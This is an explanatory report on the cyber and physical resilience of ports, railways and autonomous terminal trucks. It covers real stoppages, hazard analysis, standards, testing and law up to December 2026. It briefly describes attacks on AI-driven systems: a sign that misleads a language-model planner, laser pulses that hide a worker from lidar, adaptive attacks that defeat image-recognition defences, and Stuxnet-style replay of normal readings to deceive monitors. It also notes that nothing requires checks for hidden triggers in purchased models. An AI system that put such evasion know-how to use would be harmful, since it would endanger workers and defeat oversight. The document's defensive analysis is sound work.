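If a crane trolley moving at 3 metres a second stops abruptly, a load on 20 metres of rope swings about 4.3 metres forward (3 × √(20 / 9.8)). If the trolley instead slows evenly over one full swing, about nine seconds, the load ends up hanging almost still, but the trolley travels another 13.5 metres. An abrupt stop is better when the trolley is about to hit something, and a gradual one when people are standing near the load. Spring-applied brakes can then hold the container in the air, but it is not safe until the crane has set it down.

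### How little it takes to halt freight

If machines stop whenever something is in doubt, an attacker can halt them by creating doubt. The unauthenticated brake command on American freight trains is one way to do this, and ransomware has stopped whole terminals, but halting freight doesn't require computer skills. On 19 June 2026 a blockade stopped all traffic for five hours on the Betuweroute, the freight line from the port of Rotterdam to Germany, according to Bertram (2026), the Dutch state secretary for infrastructure. The parliamentary questions she was answering quoted a headline about train drivers stuck in a sweltering locomotive.

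Three larger stoppages show how railway safety systems respond to a false sensor reading, a false command and a lost radio link.

### The Dutch sabotage of September 2026

Railways often detect trains with track circuits. A weak current runs through the rails of each section, and the axles of a train divert it, so the signalling registers the section as occupied. A broken wire has the same effect. The design ensures that a fault stops trains instead of letting them collide.

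Suspected sabotage on 15 September 2026 exploited the Dutch rail network's safety signals. Workers checking the tracks at 5.30 in the morning found materials that did not belong there, according to *Dutch railway network disrupted by “sabotage” to tracks* (Darroch, 2026). Metal pipes on the rails made empty sections read as occupied, which turned the signals red. The red signals kept trains apart but did not fully protect them from the pipes. *Suspected sabotage sparks Dutch rail disruption* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that one train hit a pipe, injuring nobody, and that level crossings also malfunctioned.

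ProRail, which manages the tracks, first reported 20 affected places. By midday the count was 27, and trains could run again at most of those places, according to Dagblad010's *ProRail* (2026). The count eventually exceeded 35, according to Hart van Nederland's *Geen nieuwe sabotage op spoor gevonden, politie jaagt op daders* (2026). Services in the centre and east of the country stopped for much of the day, and the normal timetable resumed the next morning.

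Clearing the tracks took time because the signalling showed which section had a fault but not where in the section. Staff had to walk the whole stretch, a ProRail spokesperson explained in de Nederlandse Vereniging's *Prinsjesdag 2026* (2026). The justice minister said the police could not watch 7,000 kilometres of track.

The sabotage was evident because 20 simultaneous faults before the morning rush hour could hardly be a coincidence. The Dutch network had 302 major disruptions in the first half of 2025, or about 1.7 a day, according to a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. People, vehicles and animals on the track caused 42% of them, and technical faults, including faults in train detection, caused 38.5%. A fault caused by a single pipe might have been mistaken for an ordinary one until somebody found the pipe.

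By 2 December 2026 the police had arrested three people. They suspect a man and a woman from Drenthe of explaining at a meeting how to disrupt trains, according to Hart van Nederland's *Man (56) uit Deurne aangehouden in onderzoek naar spoorsabotage* (2026). They suspect the third, a 56-year-old man, of damaging tracks in Noord-Brabant. All three are free, and prosecutors lacked the evidence to justify detaining them, Darroch (2026) reports in *Third suspect arrested over nationwide railway sabotage campaign*. Dutch media have linked the sabotage to angry farmers on the basis of chat messages. No group has claimed responsibility, and farmers' organisations condemned the sabotage and denied involvement, according to Gore-Langton (2026) in *Rail sabotage*.

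### The Polish stop signals and the German radio outage

In an emergency, Polish railway staff can send a radio signal that makes every train within range brake automatically. The older analogue version has no authentication, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can send it. On the evening of 25 August 2023, somebody sent it near Szczecin in the north-west and halted about 20 trains. Polish media reported that the sender also broadcast the Russian anthem and part of a speech by Vladimir Putin. Traffic resumed within hours, but false signals stopped trains in other parts of the country that weekend.

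Police soon arrested two Polish men, aged 24 and 29, in Białystok in the north-east and seized radio equipment. One of the men was a police officer. There seems to be no public account of who halted the trains near Szczecin, and no widely reported verdict against the two men. The anthem suggests a Russian motive but doesn't prove one, because anybody could have played it.

Late in the evening of 23 June 2026, all trains in Germany stopped because their digital radio system, GSM-R, had failed without being attacked. Controllers use it to reach drivers and warn them of danger, and on some lines it also carries the permission to proceed. The rail network normally carries about 50,000 trains a day, according to ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains was caused by scheduled work* (2026).

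Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ausfall des Funksystems* reports the cause that Deutsche Bahn, the operator, announced three days later. Staff had replaced a network component as planned, which triggered a software fault. The radio system has two backups, an identical system and one that uses public mobile networks, and both were working. But the fault produced no error message, so the radio system did not switch to the identical backup automatically. Staff had to rule out a cyberattack before they could switch it by hand. The radio worked again after about two hours.

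| | Netherlands, 2026 | Poland, 2023 | Germany, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Objects on the rails | False stop signals by radio | Software fault after planned work |
| Extent | More than 35 places | About 20 trains near Szczecin, others that weekend | All trains |
| Duration | Much of a day | A few hours | About two hours, delays overnight |
| Response of the safety system | Set signals to red for empty sections | Braked every train that received the signal | Trains stopped, but the backup radio did not take over |
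| Investigation | Three suspects, none in custody | Two arrests, no widely reported verdict | Cause found, no attack |

The accidental stoppage was the most extensive because every train depended on one radio network. The Dutch saboteurs had to reach dozens of places to stop part of a smaller network. A port with one dispatch system and one private 5G network is more like the German case, so a single fault or intrusion could stop its whole fleet.

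The German case also shows that suspicion of an attack can prolong a stoppage. It was reasonable to check for an intruder before switching to the backup system, since an intruder in the main system might also reach the backup. A port can save time by deciding in advance which checks are necessary and who may approve the switch.

### Slowing down or leaving the lane

A truck does not have to choose between driving normally and stopping. The truck in the Simplex example, with gentle brakes that take half a second to respond, needs 12 metres to stop from 6 metres a second. From 2 metres a second, it needs:

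2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 2 metres

Slowing down therefore shortens the braking distance by 10 metres, which leaves room for a position error of up to 10 metres along the lane. The truck can still drift sideways out of its lane, but the obstacle sensors have more time. The journey takes three times as long.

If the doubt persists, the truck can leave the lane before it stops, so that it doesn't block other trucks. It can do this without satellite positioning if the parking place is near, because dead reckoning drifts by only a few tens of centimetres over 30 metres. But if a false signal has already shifted the position estimate, dead reckoning will start from the wrong place. The truck should therefore measure its movement from the last position confirmed by a second source, such as a buried transponder.

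Trains have a similar intermediate step. When a signal stays red because of a fault, the signaller can usually let a driver pass it slowly, ready to stop for anything on the track. The freight train in the ETCS example needs about 667 metres to brake from 72 kilometres an hour, but only about 50 metres from 20 kilometres an hour. A driverless train could use the same procedure if its sensors reliably detected obstacles at that shorter distance. Detection at 50 metres is much easier than detecting a person at 300 metres, although a small object on the rails may still be hard to recognise.

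### Missed attacks and false stops

A more sensitive attack detector misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and a low rate for one vehicle adds up across a fleet. Suppose each truck has one false alarm per 1,000 hours:

100 trucks × 1 / 1,000 hours = 0.1 false alarms an hour

A truck somewhere in the fleet then stops for no reason about once every ten hours, or 600 times in a year of 6,000 working hours. If each alarm stops only one truck for ten minutes, the port loses 100 truck-hours a year out of 600,000, which is negligible. If each alarm stops the whole fleet for ten minutes, the port loses 100 hours a year, or 1.7% of its working time. Fleet-wide stops would also let an attacker who can trigger an alarm in one truck stop all 100 at any time.

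Most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. If a real attack happened once every five years, there would be 3,000 false alarms for each real one. Staff who have investigated hundreds of false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

A graded response makes rare attacks easier to handle. Suppose that continuing during a real attack causes £100,000 of harm on average, and that slowing down prevents 90% of it. Slowing down costs £5 in delay, and stopping costs £50. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, the expected costs are:

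| Response | Expected cost | With p = 1 in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100,000 × p | £33 |
| Slow down | 5 + 10,000 × p | £8 |
| Stop | 50 | £50 |

With these invented figures, slowing down is cheapest when p is between about 1 in 18,000 and 1 in 220. Above 1 in 220, the truck should stop. The calculation suits doubts about a position or a message. If a person is detected in front of the truck, the safety controller should always brake, regardless of the calculation.

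Several alarms at once justify a stronger response than one. If false alarms were independent, two would occur in the same minute about once every two years, and three about once every 3,600 years. In practice, heavy rain or a radio fault can set off several at once, so three alarms together are mainly evidence that the trucks share a problem. That justifies stopping all trucks in the affected area, even before anyone knows whether an attacker is responsible.

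An attacker can also exploit the milder response of slowing down, by keeping a fleet at a third of its normal speed all day. Slow driving therefore needs a time limit, after which the trucks switch to another position source or park.

### What a remote operator can do

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, distinguish four ways for people to oversee robots in critical infrastructure. The machine can act alone within fixed limits, which suits emergency braking because a person would react too slowly. It can act while a supervisor watches and can intervene, which suits routine container moves. It can wait for a person's approval, which suits a restart after a suspected attack. And people can set the goals and limits in advance, including when the whole site stops. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend combining these modes, but their argument is general and they did not measure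 how well supervisors perform.

In a 2017 simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control of an automated car when nothing was urgent. A truck at 25 kilometres an hour travels 13 metres in the shorter time and almost 180 in the longer. A remote operator driving the truck may need longer than someone in a car, because they first have to work out from camera pictures where the truck is. The truck should therefore slow down or stop by itself before it hands over control.

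The number of vehicles per person matters just as much. One person may supervise 40 to 50 of Kalmar's driverless carriers. Suppose an operator has 50 trucks, and each needs help once every five hours for an average of four minutes. That makes ten requests an hour, which keep the operator busy for 40 minutes, or 67% of the time. If the requests come at random and vary widely in length, queueing theory gives:

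average wait = 4 × 0.67 / (1 − 0.67) = 8 minutes

A second operator cuts the average wait to about 30 seconds. But if an attack stops all 50 trucks at once, one operator needs three hours and 20 minutes to deal with them, and two operators need an hour and 40 minutes. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that streams of alerts can also overwhelm operators and delay their responses. Grouping 50 alarms with the same cause into one would help.

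An attack can mislead the operator as badly as the machine. If a false satellite signal has shifted a truck's position estimate, the control-room map still shows the truck in the middle of its lane because the map uses the same estimate. Attackers can also falsify the display itself. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became known in 2010, recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it interfered with the machines.

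The control room therefore needs a second source, such as fixed yard cameras on a separate network. To check that the pictures are live and show the right truck, an operator could make the truck flash its lights in a random pattern and look for it on a fixed camera. The operator also needs a way to stop the truck that does not depend on the dispatch system or its usual radio link.

### Working by hand

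Some evidence suggests that people can keep freight moving when computers fail, but more slowly, as they did at North Carolina's ports after the breach of August 2026. When ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in 2019, many of its plants switched to manual operation, helped by older workers who remembered the paper procedures. German railway staff restored the radio by hand.

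In all these cases, people who knew the work were available. An automated terminal may no longer have enough such people, or any vehicles with a cab for them to drive. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes over the routine work through which operators keep up their skills, and leaves them with the rare and difficult cases. Stress makes these cases harder, which is why Sharma and Pursiainen call for substantial investment in simulations and exercises.

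Felixstowe still has manually driven vehicles among its driverless trucks, so the port would keep some capacity if a fault affected only the driverless fleet. A fault in the terminal operating system would affect both kinds of vehicle, unless staff could get a recent list of containers and their positions from another source, such as a copy printed or saved offline at the start of each shift.

### Restarting after an attack

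Restarting too early can cause another stoppage, as Transnet found on the first night after the December 2026 attack. The Dutch railway had the same problem when new materials appeared on some tracks that ProRail had cleared, according to Nieuws.nl's *Nieuwe spoorstoringen door sabotage op dezelfde plekken* (2026).

After an intrusion, the port first has to isolate the affected systems. It closes suppliers' remote connections, separates the dispatch system from the office network and stops new jobs. If the trucks can still drive safely, they should park before staff cut the radio link, because otherwise they will stop wherever they are, including at junctions. Safety controllers and fixed cameras should stay on. Staff also need to copy logs and computer memory before they erase anything, or they may never learn how the intruder got in.

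Staff then restore software they know is good. A recent backup may not be safe: if an intruder entered six weeks before anyone noticed, last month's backup contains the intruder's changes too. It is safer to reinstall programs from signed originals stored offline, replace all keys and passwords, and use attestation to compare each truck's software with the port's own list. If this takes 30 minutes per truck, five technicians need ten hours for a fleet of 100. Rollback protection may reject the version the port wants to restore.

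A truck with clean software may still have the wrong position, because its stored estimate could date from the attack and the truck may have moved since. Staff can drive or tow it to a surveyed point, enter that position, and check that the satellite receiver, lidar and any transponders give the same position before the truck moves by itself. Under ETCS, a train that has lost its position can proceed slowly under the driver's responsibility until it passes a beacon. Before trains return to a section that read as occupied, somebody has to confirm that it is empty.

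Cargo records need a separate check, because a restart leaves falsified records unchanged. Random checks work poorly against a smuggler who alters only a few records. If an intruder has altered 20 records out of 20,000, staff who inspect 300 containers at random have only a 26% chance of finding even one of the 20, and they would have to inspect about 2,800 for a 95% chance. A computer can instead compare all 20,000 records with those of the shipping lines, and staff can inspect the containers whose records differ. They should also hold any container whose release rights changed during the intrusion until the shipping line confirms the change by another channel. Once work resumes, the cranes' cameras can detect false yard positions.

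The fleet can then restart in stages, beginning with a few trucks in a closed part of the yard. If 300 moves pass without an error, staff can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of moves go wrong under the same conditions. If each truck makes six moves an hour, five trucks need ten hours to complete 300 moves, and 20 trucks need two and a half. Malicious software could still stay inactive until the whole fleet is running, so the port should keep the means to isolate the fleet again. The port should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage before the restart, when no ships are waiting and nobody is under pressure to skip a stage.

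Deutsche Bahn has adopted similar precautions for maintenance. It suspended further component replacements until the manufacturer had corrected the software fault. It also decided to work on the radio system only between midnight and 4 a.m., and only on whichever of the twin systems is not in use. The radio system has to last at least ten more years because its successor will not be ready sooner.

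## Testing, certification and law

Most of these protections must be in place before an attack, so a port has to assess them when it buys and approves its trucks. A testable security claim specifies what an attacker can do and an outcome the attacker cannot cause. An example is "an attacker who can send false satellite signals but cannot enter the yard cannot make the truck drive into a closed lane".

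Engineers set out the reasons for believing a claim about a system's safety or security in an assurance case. They break the claim into smaller ones, such as "the truck detects a position error of 3 metres before it reaches the lane", and support each with a calculation, a test or an inspection. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway applications*, the European specification for railway cybersecurity, CLC/TS 50701, includes a cybersecurity case of this kind and independent acceptance. An assurance case can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of, so they begin with a hazard analysis.

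### A hazard analysis with an attacker in it

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that starts from the harm and looks for commands that could cause it, even if every part works. Older methods mostly start from a machine's parts and the ways each can fail. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) extended STPA to deliberate attacks as STPA-Sec. The steps are the same, but analysts include an attacker when they look for causes.

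When a port closes a lane so that people can work in it, the loss to prevent is an injury to a worker. The hazard is a truck that is in the lane or too close to stop before entering it.

The analysts next draw the control structure, which shows the commands each person or system gives and the information it gets back. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable one for driverless carriers. An area access system controls entry to the terminal, and a dispatch system sends each carrier the next part of its route. In this example, a supervisor closes the lane in the access system, the dispatch system plans routes around it, and each truck's safety controller can brake.

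STPA then looks for four types of unsafe command:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The dispatch system sends a truck into the closed lane |
| Not given when needed | The safety controller does not brake |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The access system unlocks the gate before the last truck has stopped |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The closure ends while someone is still in the lane |

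In the last step, the analysts look for causes of each unsafe command and write a requirement to block each cause. When the analysis includes an attacker, most of the causes are false inputs.

| False input | Why the truck enters the lane | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Record that the lane is open | The dispatch system plans a route through it | An open gate cuts the drive power of nearby trucks directly |
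| Satellite position | The truck's estimate puts it in the next lane | A buried transponder at the entrance makes any truck without a permit stop |
| Replayed "drive on" command | The truck treats it as new | Every command carries a tag, a counter and the time |
| Blocked closure message | The truck relies on an old permit | Permits expire after two seconds unless renewed |
| Laser pulses that hide a worker | The lidar reports an empty lane | The truck also brakes if the camera alone detects a person |
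| Sign pointing into the lane | A language-model planner changes the route | The truck uses only lanes in its signed mission |
| Altered braking value in the safety controller | The truck brakes too late | Changing the program requires a physical key, and each shift starts with a test stop |

The analysis also produces numbers to test. Suppose a truck travelling at 6 metres a second renews its permit just before the supervisor closes the lane. It travels 12 metres before the permit expires and another 12 metres while stopping, assuming the same brakes as in the Simplex example. This takes 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5 seconds, so the gate must stay locked for at least that long after the closure.

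If the requirements make permits expire after two seconds, anyone who jams the radio for longer can stop every truck that needs a permit. The port could limit the disruption by requiring permits only near lanes where people may work.

The carriers that Heikkilä and colleagues analysed share their roads with manually driven vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Such a site may have no gate, so protection depends more on how well the truck detects people. A truck that passes the analysis at a fenced terminal may therefore fail it at one with mixed traffic.

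Heikkilä and colleagues did not include an attacker in their analysis. They compared STPA with HAZOP, an older method that looks for deviations from the intended design, and found that the two identified mostly similar scenarios. But HAZOP assumes that the intended design is safe, while STPA can also find hazards in a system that works as designed. This is an advantage when analysing attacks, because a truck acting on false data often works as designed. The comparison involved one system and a separate small team for each method, so it does not establish which method finds more.

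STPA-Sec still depends on what its users know. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) applied STPA to automatic emergency braking by matching published sensor attacks to the causes of each hazard, so it left out unpublished attacks. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* criticises the method for neglecting security problems that don't affect safety. A port can partly correct this by adding "a container leaves with the wrong person" to its list of losses.

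### Failure rates and attackers' means

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes safety and security standards that each use four levels. A safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives the rates for levels 1 to 3 in machinery. A security level (SL) in IEC 62443, the series for industrial control systems, describes an attacker. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* and Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* summarise the definitions.

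| Level | SIL: dangerous failures per hour | SL: what the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | Mistakes and chance violations |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Simple means, few resources, general skills, low motivation |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | Sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems, moderate motivation |
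| 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | Sophisticated means, extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control systems, high motivation |

Safety integrity levels (SIL) and security levels (SL) have similar numbering but measure different things. A scanner with SIL 2 does not automatically have SL 2, and no formula converts one into the other. IEC (2022) gives the example of a safety function that reduces risk by a factor of 80, so that a fatal accident expected every 10 years becomes one expected every 800. An attacker who bypasses the function can cause the accident at any time.

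A safety integrity level (SIL) covers mistakes in specification and development as well as worn parts, because the standard requires care in both. IEC (2022) cites a British study of 34 control-system incidents, in which 44% resulted mainly from a faulty specification and 21% from errors in design, installation or commissioning. Careful development also removes some of the flaws an attacker could use.

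Strictly, a security level is a list of seven numbers, according to IEC's overview of the series, covering identification, permissions, integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability, in that order. One example in the overview is (3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3), which puts confidentiality and response to events at level 1. These levels could mostly suit a truck's command link, since a brake command needs little secrecy, but a port that wants to detect intruders quickly would want a higher level for response to events.

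Old equipment that cannot meet a requirement can reach a security level through a compensating countermeasure. For example, a port could put a crane controller that cannot check passwords in a locked cabinet behind a separate login server. An assessor then has to judge whether the substitute withstands the same attacker.

OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, recommends SL 2 as a baseline for most industrial sites and SL 3 for critical infrastructure such as energy and water. The attackers a port faces do not always match a single level. A cocaine smuggler, for example, may be highly motivated and well funded but have only ordinary computer skills.

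The larger limitation is that IEC 62443 protects only computers and data. A laser can make a lidar produce false readings, which can still arrive unaltered, on time and from an identified device. A truck could therefore have a high security level in all seven categories and still drive into a person.

### When an urgent patch needs a new safety approval

Once a system has been tested, safety engineers try to leave it unchanged, but security engineers want to fix every serious flaw within days. Van Gulijk (2024) explains that a significant change to a railway requires a structured risk assessment and an independent assessor. Patching certain components can therefore invalidate the evidence used to approve a train.

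EPSF's *Strategic Position Report* (2025), in which the French railway safety authority summarises discussions with the industry, concludes that approval is often too slow for urgent patches. Suppose that two serious flaws a year appear at random, and that assessing each patch takes four months. The chance that a train has at least one known, unpatched flaw at a given moment is:

1 − e^(−2 × 4/12) = 49%

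If each patch takes two weeks instead, the chance is about 7%. But a hurried patch can introduce a braking fault, so speed should not be the only goal.

EPSF reports a proposal to agree in advance on a list of "cyber critical assets", such as firewalls, designed so that patching them cannot affect safety. The railway could then update a firewall without reassessing the controllers behind it. Separating the planner from the safety controller therefore helps with approval as well as protection, but not when the flaw is in the safety controller itself.

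European law handles a train's safety and its cybersecurity separately. According to the *Annex to the Expert Guidance* (2026) from UNIFE, the association of European rail suppliers, a security patch should not normally require a new assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act, but the railway still has to analyse every change under the vehicle authorisation rules. The authority that approves the train checks that the applicant has declared compliance with the cybersecurity law, but does not review the evidence. UNIFE defends this separation as efficient, but it means no single authority has to check whether the train stays safe during an attack.

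Analysts can look for conflicts between safety and security before a system is built. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes earlier work by Pereira and colleagues that combined STPA with an American guide to security risks and automatically compared pairs of safety and security measures. In a port, such a comparison could show that a rule for locking idle screens would delay a remote operator who has to stop a truck.

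### What each kind of test can show

No single test covers the whole path from a false input to a collision.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Results of thousands of attacks, including ones too dangerous to try | Effects that the model omits, such as a worn brake or wet lens |
| Replica of a terminal's computers | How an intruder moves between systems, and how staff respond | How real vehicles move |
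| Red-team exercise, in which specialists act as attackers | Whether a skilled team can reach a goal within a given time | What a team with more time or other skills could do |
| Field trial | How the real machine responds in real weather and traffic | Rare conditions and attacks that are too dangerous or illegal to try |

Field trials of satellite spoofing are especially difficult because a false signal can affect other people's receivers, and most countries prohibit such transmissions without permission. A port can instead test an autonomous truck in a shielded hall, feed it false data by cable, or replay a recorded drive in software. Each method leaves out some real conditions, such as the truck's movement or the way steel container stacks reflect the signal.

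Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, describe an Australian project that ran wargames on a simulated port. The simulation used 55 virtual machines to represent the port's office computers, public services, connected sensors and industrial controls. In each exercise, four attackers faced ten defenders, who used CyberAlly, an assistant built on a language model. The attackers falsified depth readings for the port's 20-kilometre shipping channel, tampered with an iron-ore conveyor, and targeted an autonomous train that supplied the port.

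In the train scenario, the attackers tried to disrupt the train and its unloading through the system that controls its speed and brakes. CyberAlly detected abnormal commands, alerted engineers and isolated the affected controllers. The researchers call this a supply-chain attack, but the target was the supply of goods, and they do not describe a compromised software supplier.

Mohsin and colleagues report that CyberAlly cut the share of false alarms from 70% to 35% and shortened investigations from three hours to one. In the conveyor and web-server attacks, the average time to restore service fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. The developers had trained CyberAlly on data from five such exercises, so it may perform worse against unfamiliar attacks.

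These results describe the defenders' work, not the train's behaviour. The defenders typically needed 20 to 40 minutes to resolve an incident, and a train at 20 metres a second travels 24 kilometres in 20 minutes. Only an on-board protection system could prevent a collision in that time. Isolating a controller on a moving train can also be dangerous, and a test with virtual machines does not show whether the train would then brake.

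Fraunhofer's *More IT security in port terminals* describes AUTOSEC, a German project that planned to compare real vehicles with a digital replica. The software simulated how a terminal should operate and looked for differences from what happened. It was designed to detect a fault, locate it and shut down only the affected part. The researchers scheduled three months of initial trials at Wilhelmshaven and at Magdeburg's inland port. At Wilhelmshaven, they planned to monitor the position, direction and speed of automated straddle carriers. Fraunhofer gives no results.

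The comparison should detect a carrier that stops or slows unexpectedly. But it would miss a carrier that reports the expected position because of a false satellite signal, unless the replica also receives data from fixed cameras. An attacker who can change the job orders could also make the replica and the real carriers follow the same false plan.

According to World Port Development, Germany's iPORTUS project plans to test autonomous port vessels, hardened against cyberattacks, in normal port operations. It aims to turn the results into operating models that authorities can approve.

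### Why a fixed set of attacks is a weak test

Suppose 1% of the patterns an attacker could print would hide a person from a truck's detector. If a laboratory tests 50 randomly chosen patterns, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none works and the truck passes. An attacker who tries 300 patterns on a copy of the software has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

Real attackers do better than random choice because they study the defence and change their method. In the umbrella experiment with tracking drones, the researchers redesigned their pattern to get past a consistency check that had caught most earlier attempts. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences for image-recognition models, whose developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

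A supplier can also tune a truck to a published test. The truck may then recognise the test patterns without becoming more resistant to others. A fixed test is still useful for finding known flaws and checking that an update hasn't reintroduced them.

A stronger test gives skilled attackers the truck's design, a test vehicle and time to adapt, including after the supplier has fixed the first flaws. A port learns more from "three specialists with full access failed to make the truck enter a closed lane in six weeks" than from "the truck resisted 50 of 50 attacks". Even so, the first result holds only for that team, that software version and that amount of time.

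Some protections depend less on predicting the attacker's next method. A correctly implemented 64-bit authentication tag resists forgery by anyone who lacks the key, and a gate that physically cuts the drive power works regardless of what the planner has computed. An assurance case is stronger if it relies on such protections where possible and uses adaptive tests for perception, which has no comparable guarantee.

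### The law in December 2026

American law regulates port operators and railways, while European law also regulates the machines they buy.

| Rule | Applies to | Dates | Testing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Coast Guard cyber rule | Port facilities with a federal security plan, US-flagged ships | In force since 16 July 2025, cybersecurity plans due by 16 July 2027 | Two drills and an exercise a year, a penetration test when the plan is renewed |
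| US rail security directives | Higher-risk railways | First issued in December 2021, renewed since | Regular assessment of security measures |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Cranes, terminal trucks and other machines | From 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer chooses tests to suit the risk |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with digital elements | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | "Effective and regular" security tests, with no fixed list |
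| EU NIS2 Directive | Larger port and railway operators, among others | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Procedures for checking that measures work |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | In force since August 2024, with duties starting in stages | Evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

The Coast Guard rule already requires operators to report cyber incidents, and staff had to complete their first training by 12 January 2026. By July 2027, each operator must also name a cybersecurity officer, assess its systems and submit a plan for approval. Operators usually need a penetration test only every five years, when the plan expires, and the rule does not require testers to attack a moving vehicle.

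The Transportation Security Administration's rail directives require railways to report incidents within 24 hours, separate their networks, control access and monitor for intruders. In November 2024 the agency proposed permanent rules to replace the directives. Federal rules for positive train control require cryptographic authentication of its radio messages. These rules don't cover the end-of-train device, so a train can have both a protected radio system and an unprotected one.

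American rules normally require small drones to stay within the pilot's sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. In August 2025 the agency proposed rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight, including cybersecurity duties for operators. *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* (Sheh, Geappen and Harriss) found few resources that help ordinary users apply existing standards to drones, and recommended two voluntary risk frameworks from the standards agency NIST. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) points out that authorities have few technical means to keep a drone out of an area they have only just closed. The restrictions on foreign-made drones are separate from these rules and do not require testing of how well a drone resists attack.

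The EU Machinery Regulation comes closest to a general duty to resist subversion. Where the risk justifies it, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. The directive it replaces, which applies until January 2027, has no such wording. Some safety components that use machine learning will also need an outside assessor. The regulation does not cover ordinary trains.

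Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, new products must meet security requirements, and manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. UNIFE notes that the act makes no exception for railway projects already under way, so one fleet delivered over several years may contain both compliant and non-compliant trains.

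EPSF describes NIS2 as mainly a law for organisations and the Cyber Resilience Act as a law for products. NIS2 requires operators to manage risks, including those from suppliers, and to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Management must approve and oversee the security measures, and can be held liable for breaches (Europe's Rail, *SP SEC Regulatory Compliance*, 2026).

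The AI Act's list of high-risk infrastructure covers road traffic, digital infrastructure and utilities but, according to Sharma and Pursiainen's summary, doesn't name ports or railways. The act as adopted in 2024 could still apply to a terminal truck, because it also covers AI safety components in machinery. It requires high-risk systems to resist attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples, and to allow human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

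These EU laws do not govern how Felixstowe operates. Large British ports and railways have had security and reporting duties under the Network and Information Systems Regulations since 2018. NPSA, the British agency for protective security, has a code of practice for railways that covers cyber, physical and personnel security together.

### Railway and driverless-truck standards

Laws usually leave technical detail to standards. EPSF found that European technical rules for railways hardly mention cybersecurity, although one refers to a signalling standard that does mention it. CLC/TS 50701 adapts industrial security to railways, and an international successor, IEC 63452, was still under development in November 2025. iTeh Standards' *Railway applications* (2025) describes a draft that also covers old equipment.

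EN 50159 covers safety messages between railway systems. Its 2010 edition requires designers to consider repeated, delayed, altered and forged messages, and to use cryptography on networks that outsiders can reach. The final vote on a new edition closed in May 2026, with publication planned for 9 July, according to iTeh Standards' *EN 50159:2026* (2026).

ISO 3691-4 sets safety requirements for driverless industrial trucks, including reliable braking and detection of people. A review by the Finnish research centre VTT also covers ISO 17757, for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, and UL 4600, a framework for a complete safety case. Sharma and Pursiainen discuss two newer ISO documents on AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes conventional safety functions around a machine controlled by AI, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers how people can monitor such a system and take control.

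Road vehicles have stricter security rules. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to manage cyber risks before a vehicle type can be approved, and its list of threats includes false satellite messages. A terminal truck that never leaves the port normally doesn't need this approval, but it would need it to make the short trips on public roads that Cracknell expects.

### What no rule requires anyone to test

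None of these laws or standards prescribes a test in which attackers try to deceive the sensors of a moving terminal truck or train and change their method when an attempt fails. Several require, in general terms, protection against attacks, but the manufacturer or operator largely decides which attacks to test. A network penetration test can satisfy a security rule, and a test of whether a truck brakes for a dummy can satisfy a safety rule, without anyone testing whether the truck still brakes during an attack.

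The rules also do not set a maximum time for restarting a whole fleet after an intrusion. They do not require a search for hidden triggers in a purchased model, or a test of whether a dispatch system rejects a false order sent from a valid account. A port that wants evidence on these points has to ask for it in the purchase contract. The contract should specify the assumed attacker, the outcome to prevent, how long the testers will have, and which later software changes require a new test.
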